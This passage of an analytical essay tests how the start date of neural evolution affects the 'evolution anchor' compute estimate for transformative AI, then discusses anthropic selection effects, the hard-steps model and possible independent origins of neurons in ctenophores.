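| 700 Ma | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | The older clock, with neurons arising late |
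| 800 Ma | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | The older clock, with neurons arising early |
| 1,000 Ma | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | The earliest part of the animal stem |

The highest total is about 1.9 times the lowest. Cotra lowered her estimate by the same factor when she rounded 600 million years down to 10¹⁶ seconds, so undoing the rounding changes the anchor as much as moving from the youngest date to the oldest. All five totals are higher than her 10⁴¹.

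A factor of 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the estimate, where the population figure alone has a hundredfold range. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* includes a scale that Misha Yagudin suggested for judging the compute needed to simulate an environment. On that scale, an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, an extra 100% would be concerning, and a factor of ten would be a mistake. The extra 90% from the start date would be nearly concerning by that standard, which is too strict for an estimate this uncertain.

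### If early animals computed less

Cotra multiplied a single rate by a length of time. If the rate changed, the total is an integral:

*C(T) = ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt*

Here *t* is the time before the present, *T* is the start date and *R(t)* is the computation per second of all animals alive at time *t*. If *R* is always 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the integral reduces to Cotra's multiplication.

Moving the start date back by a million years adds a million years of computation at *R(T)*, the rate at the very beginning, regardless of how much later animals computed. So the importance of the start date depends on how much computation took place when neurons were new, which is the period biologists know least about.

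Suppose that animals before 540 Ma together performed 1% as much computation per second as later ones:

- From 540 Ma to the present: 1.70 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 1.70 × 10⁴¹ FLOP
- From 1,000 to 540 Ma: 1.45 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²³ FLOP/s = 1.45 × 10³⁹ FLOP

The extra 460 million years add less than 1% to the total. The effect is still small if the early rate was 10% of the later one:

| Rate before 540 Ma, relative to later | Start at 600 Ma | Start at 1,000 Ma | Difference |
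|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.89 × 10⁴¹ | 3.16 × 10⁴¹ | 67% |
| 10% | 1.72 × 10⁴¹ | 1.85 × 10⁴¹ | 7% |
| 1% | 1.71 × 10⁴¹ | 1.72 × 10⁴¹ | Under 1% |

A start at 1,000 Ma would give ten times the total of a start at 540 Ma only if animals before the Cambrian performed more than ten times as much computation per second as later animals. Nothing in the fossil record suggests that they did.

### How scarce were the first animals?

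Fossils can't show how many animals lived before the Cambrian, so the evidence about the early rate is indirect. Early animals had enough time to become numerous, since a population that doubled once a year would grow from one animal to 10²¹ in about 70 years. If they were scarce, food, oxygen or habitat must have limited their numbers.

The clearest difference from today is where animals lived. Most nematodes now live in soil or in sediment on the sea floor, but Ediacaran animals barely burrowed, and none had moved onto land. Cotra used a single nematode population for all of history, and today's soil nematodes equal about 44% of it. The oldest nematode fossils, from a land deposit, are about 407 million years old. If soil nematodes are counted only from that date and the other 56% of the population stays constant, the total is 1.5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP for a start at 540 Ma and 2.3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP for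 a start at 1,000 Ma. This correction reduces the spread from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Soil nematodes are probably older than their first fossil, which would make the correction slightly smaller.

Oxygen and food were probably scarce in the sea as well, which would have favoured small bodies, but small animals can still be numerous. Nematodes are tiny and outnumber almost every other kind of animal, and many of them eat bacteria, which were plentiful long before animals existed. This is the best argument for Cotra's view that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed much the same.

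Small bodies limit the number of neurons. Cotra imagined the first nervous system as a few dozen cells, whereas the nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. With so few neurons per animal, a population as large as today's would have performed perhaps a tenth as much computation, and one a tenth as large about 1%. Both tenths are guesses, but they make the 1% case a reasonable illustration. The early rate was very probably lower than the later one, and a lower early rate makes the start date matter less.

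The neuron count by Shulman and Bostrom leads to the same conclusion. It covers insects, copepods (small crustaceans), birds, reptiles and mammals, none of which has known fossils from before the Cambrian. An estimate that tracked these groups through time, instead of applying the modern count to a billion years, would add almost nothing for the time before 540 Ma.

### How the other inputs compare

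Cotra used 10²¹ nematodes, the middle of a range from 10²⁰ to 10²². Using either end instead would change the anchor by a factor of ten.

The start date adds little to this uncertainty. The population range extends one order of magnitude either side of its middle, while the dates from 540 to 1,000 Ma extend about 0.13 of an order either side of theirs. If the two errors are independent, the combined range extends √(1² + 0.13²) ≈ 1.01 orders either side. Knowing exactly when the first neuron evolved would therefore narrow the combined range by only about 1%.

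The computation per neuron has a still wider range. Shulman and Bostrom consider models of very different complexity, from ones that treat groups of neurons as a unit to ones that divide each neuron into many electrical compartments:

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to rerun a billion years in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
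| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Many compartments | 1.2–12 billion | 1.2 × 10⁴³–1.2 × 10⁴⁴ |

The last column multiplies each figure for FLOP/s per neuron by Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons, then by a billion, because the computer has to run a billion times faster than evolution did. They give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. Reaching 10³¹ would require a model that performs one operation per neuron every 17 minutes, and they don't mention a model that simple. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least compute twice, but they don't show the intermediate steps.

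These figures are speeds, so they must be multiplied by a year of running time to be comparable with Cotra's total. At the lower end, 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year is 3.2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. That equals Cotra's estimate with a start date of 1,000 Ma, because 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s each give the same rate as her 10²¹ nematodes at 10⁴ FLOP/s each. The upper end is about 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The range therefore still covers ten orders of magnitude, while changing the start date moves the total by about a quarter of an order.

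Shulman and Bostrom also chose a deliberately generous length of time, a billion years, which they describe as "longer than the existence of nervous systems as we know them". Using 600 million years instead would lower every figure in the last column by 40%. They expected engineers to save far more compute by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies, such as repeating mutations that have always been lethal, but couldn't say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

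### Starting before or after the first neuron

A start date can change the total enormously if it also changes what counts as computation. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) refers to nearly four billion years of evolutionary computation, which takes the count back to early life. The longer time alone would make Cotra's total about six times larger than a start at 600 Ma would. The number of organisms would matter much more. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4–6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) alive today, billions of times the number of nematodes. If each performed one operation per second, an arbitrary figure, four billion years of prokaryotes would give about 6 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

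Nobody has a good way to estimate how much computation a cell does, because it is unclear which of its chemical reactions should count. Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum, an earlier writer on the subject, thought some developments relevant to AI, in how genomes are organised, came before nervous systems. If Baum is right, the choice of starting event matters far more than the exact age of the first neuron.

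Hannun mainly asks where engineers should begin if they want to evolve intelligence on a computer. A later starting point shortens the run but means the designer must specify a more complicated organism. Hannun suggests scoring each starting point for complexity and remaining time, then choosing the one with the lowest total. On Hannun's rough timeline, this favours the first large multicellular organisms, about a billion years ago. The complexity scores are Hannun's own judgement, so the result is not independent evidence for the billion-year figure. The result would also apply to a simulation even if neurons first evolved much later.

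Ahuja and Schmidt also suggest that a simulation might skip long periods of evolution in which little relevant to intelligence happened, though they don't know which periods those were. If the earliest stretch of animal history was one of them, a simulation could leave it out, however long it was.

### A billion years in other estimates

Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the evolution anchor and tried to measure the effect of each. Their list covers the missing environment, the possibility that Earth was lucky, future breakthroughs in AI, the range of brain designs that evolution explored, and the inefficiency of evolutionary search, but not the start date. This is weak evidence that nobody had criticized the date, because they spent only about three hours looking and released their review as an unpolished draft. Still, the omission makes sense because the date changes the total so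 little.

They mistakenly treat a billion years as 10¹⁶ seconds, which also affects their other figures. They estimate that running the hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ for a simulation of the atmosphere. The correct figures are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 1.3 × 10³⁰, which are still far too small to affect a total of 10⁴¹. They use the same conversion when they summarize the blogger Meandering Moose's estimate for simulating every atom in every living thing. The result should be 3 × 10⁶⁰ FLOP, not 10⁶⁰, though neither amount is feasible.

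Ege Erdil's estimate avoids counting animals. It begins with the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a computer to use when it erases one bit of information. This minimum rises in proportion to temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps:

1. Earth receives and gives off about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year.
2. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Earth's energy could therefore pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.
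3. Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
5. Real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit, which removes four or five.
6. Evolution uses only a small part of Earth's energy, which removes another two or three.

This leaves between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10³⁶, and multiplying by a billion years gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP. With 600 million years, the result would be 6 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

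The constant rate is easier to defend here than in Cotra's calculation, because the supply of sunlight has changed far less than the number of animals. But sunlight also reached Earth before neurons existed, so the method gives no reason to use a billion years. Starting at the origin of life would give about 4 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil treats the billion-year figure as a safe upper bound. It already includes a reduction of about five orders of magnitude because the Landauer limit is so loose. Changing the date could lower it by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

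Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a human body or brain uses for each FLOP. They also assumed a billion years, and got upper bounds of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ for the brain, both slightly below Cotra's total. Their best guesses are far lower, at about 2 × 10³⁷ for the body and 9 × 10³⁷ for the brain.

The change in efficiency can't explain these results by itself. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of Earth's energy would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have removed most of that energy elsewhere in their model, and those deductions determine the result. Shortening the history to 600 million years would lower the bound for the body only from 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ to 1.0 × 10⁴⁰.

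### From a factor of 1.9 to months

A forecaster who accepted the evolution anchor would predict transformative AI when developers could afford that much computation. Changing the start date would shift the forecast by the time the available computation takes to grow 1.9-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, 1.9-fold growth takes log(1.9) ÷ log(5) = 0.40 years, or just under five months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which gives a shift of about four to six months.

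Other growth rates give different answers:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and algorithmic efficiency combined | 10.7× | About 3 months |
| Computation used to train frontier models | 5× | Just under 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | About 8 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | About 19 months |
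| Commodity computers, as of 2012 | 1.4× | About 22 months |

The combined rate comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and the rate for commodity computers comes from Shulman and Bostrom. When they wrote, choosing 540 or 1,000 Ma would have made a difference of almost two years. Companies have since increased their spending on training so quickly that the difference is now less than half a year.

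Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was more than 14 orders of magnitude short of the anchor. At that rate, developers would need about 20.8 years from that run to reach the total for 540 Ma and 21.2 years to reach the total for 1,000 Ma. Few industries could multiply their main input by hundreds of trillions in two decades. If growth slowed to the pace of chip performance per dollar, the choice of date would change the wait by about a year and a half, but the anchor would be more than 80 years away.

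The effect on Cotra's overall forecast is smaller still, because she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. If her forecast were a simple weighted average of the dates from each anchor, a five-month change in the evolution anchor's date would move it by about two weeks. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, a critic of the forecast who considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient, would reduce the weight to 3%, which would shrink the change to four or five days. Cotra combined probability distributions rather than averaging dates, so the effect on her median would differ somewhat, but it would be similarly small.

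### The anchor in 2026

Forecasters now rarely need the evolution anchor, because they can measure what AI systems do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, credits forecasts based on the brain's computing power with a surprisingly good record. But the group prefers to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need by extrapolating benchmark results. Its main benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog, uses the same measure and describes predictions about software engineering made only a month earlier as already much too conservative.

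The forecast dates for advanced AI are also much earlier than the anchor would suggest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even a hundredfold increase over Grok 4's training compute by then would reach only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

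A commenter on Erdil's post argued that this kind of gap discredits the anchor, because a theory in which intelligence requires evolution's computation fails to explain the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the anchor is an upper bound, so success with much less computation doesn't contradict it. That is right, but the bound is now too far above what existing systems needed to help anyone choose between forecasts of 2027 and 2040. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, all the computation that went into Grok 4 equals about 50 seconds of animal history.

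The anchor is still somewhat useful to people who expect current methods to stall well short of transformative AI. If they do, benchmark trends would stop being a reliable guide, and a rough limit based on evolution might be better than none. Better estimates of early animal populations, computation per neuron and how lucky evolution was would improve that limit more than a more precise start date would.

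## What would a second origin say about how hard neurons were to evolve?

The date of the first neurons barely changes the evolution anchor, but accounting for luck could change it enormously. If neurons, or any other step toward human intelligence, evolved through a rare accident, then evolution would usually need more computation to produce human intelligence than it used on Earth. If neurons evolved independently more than once, that would suggest that they, at least, didn't need such an accident.

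### Why human history can't settle it

Whether neurons evolve on half of all planets with life or on one in a trillion, every species that needs them to be intelligent will find them in its ancestry. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own history how likely neurons were to evolve. Carter (1983), who introduced the argument to evolutionary biology, held that scientists should allow for their own limits as living organisms, just as they already allow for the limits of their instruments. Shulman and Bostrom include nervous systems among the developments whose difficulty this effect might hide.

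If only one in a million Earth-like planets produces intelligence, someone who reran evolution would need about a million runs on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from a group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group has ancestors who succeeded, so our own ancestors' success is not evidence about how hard it was to succeed. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the self-indication assumption, someone who began undecided between the two would conclude, without any fossil evidence, that the first is about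 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier.

On that view, neurons were almost certainly not extraordinarily hard to evolve, so the evidence from ctenophores hardly matters. But the same assumption makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we initially give that a nonzero probability. This is a strong conclusion to draw from our existence alone. The biological evidence matters much more under the self-sampling assumption.

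### Evidence that partly escapes the selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Humans could have evolved without it, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

They apply similar reasoning to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, as did crows and elephants, starting from more recent ancestors shared with humans. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal was probably not extraordinarily hard.

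They stop short of neurons because they assume that nervous systems evolved "only once in Earth's history" and might therefore have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Shulman makes the same exception in slides on the same subject.

Independent origins would remove the reason for the exception. This follows from Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning, though they don't claim it themselves. Ctenophores are not human ancestors, so if they evolved neurons separately, human existence didn't guarantee that event. Humans can depend on organisms outside their lineage, as they do on the bacteria that first made oxygen, but there is no obvious way in which human evolution depended on ctenophores having neurons.

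A confirmed second origin could be strong evidence that neurons were easy to evolve. Suppose, for illustration, that a second lineage has a 50% chance of evolving neurons if the step is easy and a one-in-a-million chance if it is hard. A second origin would then be 500,000 times as likely if the step is easy as if it is hard.

Nobody has confirmed a second origin, and this weakens the argument far more than one might expect. Suppose the known facts about ctenophores are three times as probable if their neurons arose independently as they are with a single origin. The two hypotheses then compare as follows:

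- Easy step: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2
- Hard step: almost exactly 1, because a second origin almost never happens

The evidence favours an easy step by only two to one. Changing the assumed difficulty can't raise this ratio above three to one, because the evidence for an easy step can't be stronger than the evidence for the second origin it depends on. Anyone with good reason to think neurons were extremely hard to evolve should also be more sceptical that ctenophores evolved them separately.

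### Only the last step

Even a confirmed second origin would not show that neurons are easy to evolve from scratch. Ctenophores and the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians started with the same ion channels and secretory machinery, much of it older than animals. Marine Biological Laboratory's *Comb Jellies Uniquely Evolved to Sense Their World* describes another part they likely shared, piezo channels, which turn touch and pressure into signals and seem to have changed very little in ctenophores. If evolving these parts took extraordinary luck, that luck was needed only once, because both lineages inherited them.

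Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem for eyes. Animals have evolved many kinds of eyes, but all of them use opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The variety of eyes therefore shows that eyes are easy to evolve for an animal with opsins. Likewise, two origins of neurons would show that neurons are easy to evolve for an animal whose cells already secrete signals and respond to changes in voltage.

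Moroz and Romanova go further and argue that four lineages separately evolved systems for coordinating their cells, starting from a common ancestor without nerves. If they are right, early animals evolved some kind of coordination easily. But because all four lineages had the same ancestor, they are independent evidence only about the last step, and everything before it counts as a single case. Nautilus' *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It’s Serious About Making Brains* quotes Moroz's broader conclusion that complexity "can happen more than once", which is fair if we keep in mind how much the lineages had in common.

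A second kind of neuron might also be a poor foundation for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom raise this worry about octopus brains, comparing them to programs that beat people at chess but can't be adapted to much else. It applies more strongly to ctenophores, which have had neurons for hundreds of millions of years without evolving anything like an octopus's abilities. Humans had to descend from a lineage whose neurons could support intelligence, so that lineage is a biased sample, and ctenophores would be the only unbiased one. A second origin would therefore be good evidence that neurons are easy to evolve, but only very slight evidence that most kinds of neuron don't lead to intelligence.

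According to the University of Bergen, Ferraioli and colleagues (2026) found that the gravity-sensing organ of ctenophores is unexpectedly complex, resembles an elementary brain and has a pattern of gene activity unlike any other. The team suggests that ctenophores centralised their nervous system independently. Ctenophores could have done so with neurons inherited from the common ancestor of all animals, so the finding is better evidence that centralisation is easy to evolve than that neurons are.

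### A single origin could also be easy

Even if neurons arose only once, that would not show that the step was hard. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why an easy innovation might appear only once in the history of life.

One possibility is pre-emption, where the first organisms with an innovation fill the available niches and outcompete any later lineage just beginning to evolve it. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility for nervous systems. An animal with its first few crude neurons would have had little chance against predators whose nervous systems had been evolving for 50 million years.

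Extinct lineages may also have left no trace. Mills and colleagues give the example of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Biologists long thought that plastids had evolved from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired similar structures separately about 90–140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If that small group had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody would know that photosynthesis had entered complex cells twice. A small group of soft-bodied animals with its own kind of neuron could have vanished in the same way.

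Sponges and placozoans have had many of the parts of a neuron for over half a billion years. If their ancestors never had neurons, neither lineage has evolved them in that time. This counts a little against the step being very easy, although pre-emption by animals that already had neurons could explain it, and sponges may have no use for neurons.

### The hard-steps model

Carter's selection argument led to a model that uses timing instead of repeated origins. A *hard step* is an event that intelligent life requires but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The model describes the few planets where every hard step happens.

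Shulman and Bostrom explain it with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take between 0.01 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. In the rare successes, the easy locks still open quickly, but the hard ones all take about the same time, because anyone who spent 100 hours on a lock would have failed. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. The time left at the end is also about as long as a hard lock takes.

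Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general result. If a planet is habitable for a time *t* and passes *n* hard steps, the expected time of step number *m* is:

*m × t / (n + 1)*

If humans appeared about 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the best fit is four hard steps, about 1.1 billion years apart. Carter first proposed one or two steps, then a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Watson now favours two or three, because some steps had to wait for slow changes to the planet, such as the build-up of oxygen.

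Mills and colleagues compiled eight published lists of hard steps, and none has a separate entry for neurons or nervous systems. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans, and four include complex animal bodies. Watson doubts that complex bodies were a hard step, because they evolved several times in different groups, and a hard step happening twice would be "unlikely in the extreme". By that standard, neurons wouldn't qualify either if they evolved more than once independently, although an earlier step that both lineages inherited could still have been hard.

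Watson's model also gives a reason not to count animals and neurons as two hard steps, although he doesn't discuss this case. With four hard steps in 5.7 billion years, the chance that two particular neighbouring steps fall within 100 million years of each other is 1 − (1 − 0.1/5.7)⁴, or about 7%. So if neurons evolved soon after the first animals, at least one of the two events was probably easy.

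Mills and colleagues doubt there were any hard steps. They argue that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere had almost none for the first half of Earth's history. It is still unclear whether low oxygen held animals back after that. Mills and colleagues discuss nervous systems briefly, stressing the continuity from microbes to brains and mentioning that animals with nerve nets can learn in simple ways without a brain.

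Their alternative fits a second origin well. When a change in the environment removes a barrier, several lineages that are ready for an innovation may evolve it at about the same time. Two separate origins of neurons soon after oxygen became sufficient would be an example, though they don't make this argument. They also don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson accepts that their explanation is defensible.

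### How large a correction?

In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil first divided the anchor by the probability that one planet's computation is enough, but this probability could be almost arbitrarily small. A commenter pointed out that running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. Erdil then used the hard-steps model to estimate how much longer that search would have to run.

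If evolution needs *N* hard steps, the chance of completing them in a short time *T* is proportional to *Tᴺ*. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance with one step, but raises it about a thousandfold with ten. From Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilisations arise, Erdil took the chance of success on one planet to be about 10⁻²⁰ in 10 billion years. Making success likely then requires about 20/*N* orders of magnitude more time, and so more computation. Erdil gives the results for one, two and ten steps, and the same formula gives the other two:

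| Change to the anchor | Factor | Time for training compute to grow that much at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hard step | 10²⁰ | 29 years |
| 2 hard steps | 10¹⁰ | 14 years |
| 3 hard steps | 5 million | 9.5 years |
| 6 hard steps | 2,000 | 5 years |
| 10 hard steps | 100 | 3 years |
| Start at 1,000 Ma instead of 540 Ma | 1.9 | Just under 5 months |

Ahuja and Schmidt credit Erdil with a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP. They don't show how they got this figure, but they give Hanson's plausible range as three to twelve hard steps, and three steps would give slightly more than six orders. If Watson is right that there were only two or three hard steps, the correction could be larger. Even the smallest correction in the table is about 50 times the effect of the start date.

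Erdil also suggests that no correction may be needed. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to be one. If everything important for general intelligence evolved during that change, luck can be ignored. This argument depends on when the wait began. The wait was short if evolution had to start from an ape, but Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and a wait that long is compatible with a hard step.

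The anchor depends on whether any hard step came after the first neurons, because it doesn't require anyone to repeat what came before them. If neurons were the last hard step, engineers could avoid the difficulty by starting with artificial ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons already predict their behaviour impressively well, but might still miss something important. A second origin would make it less likely that early neurons depended on some rare trick that these models lack. It would not reduce any correction for later hard steps, for which the abilities of octopuses and crows are better evidence.
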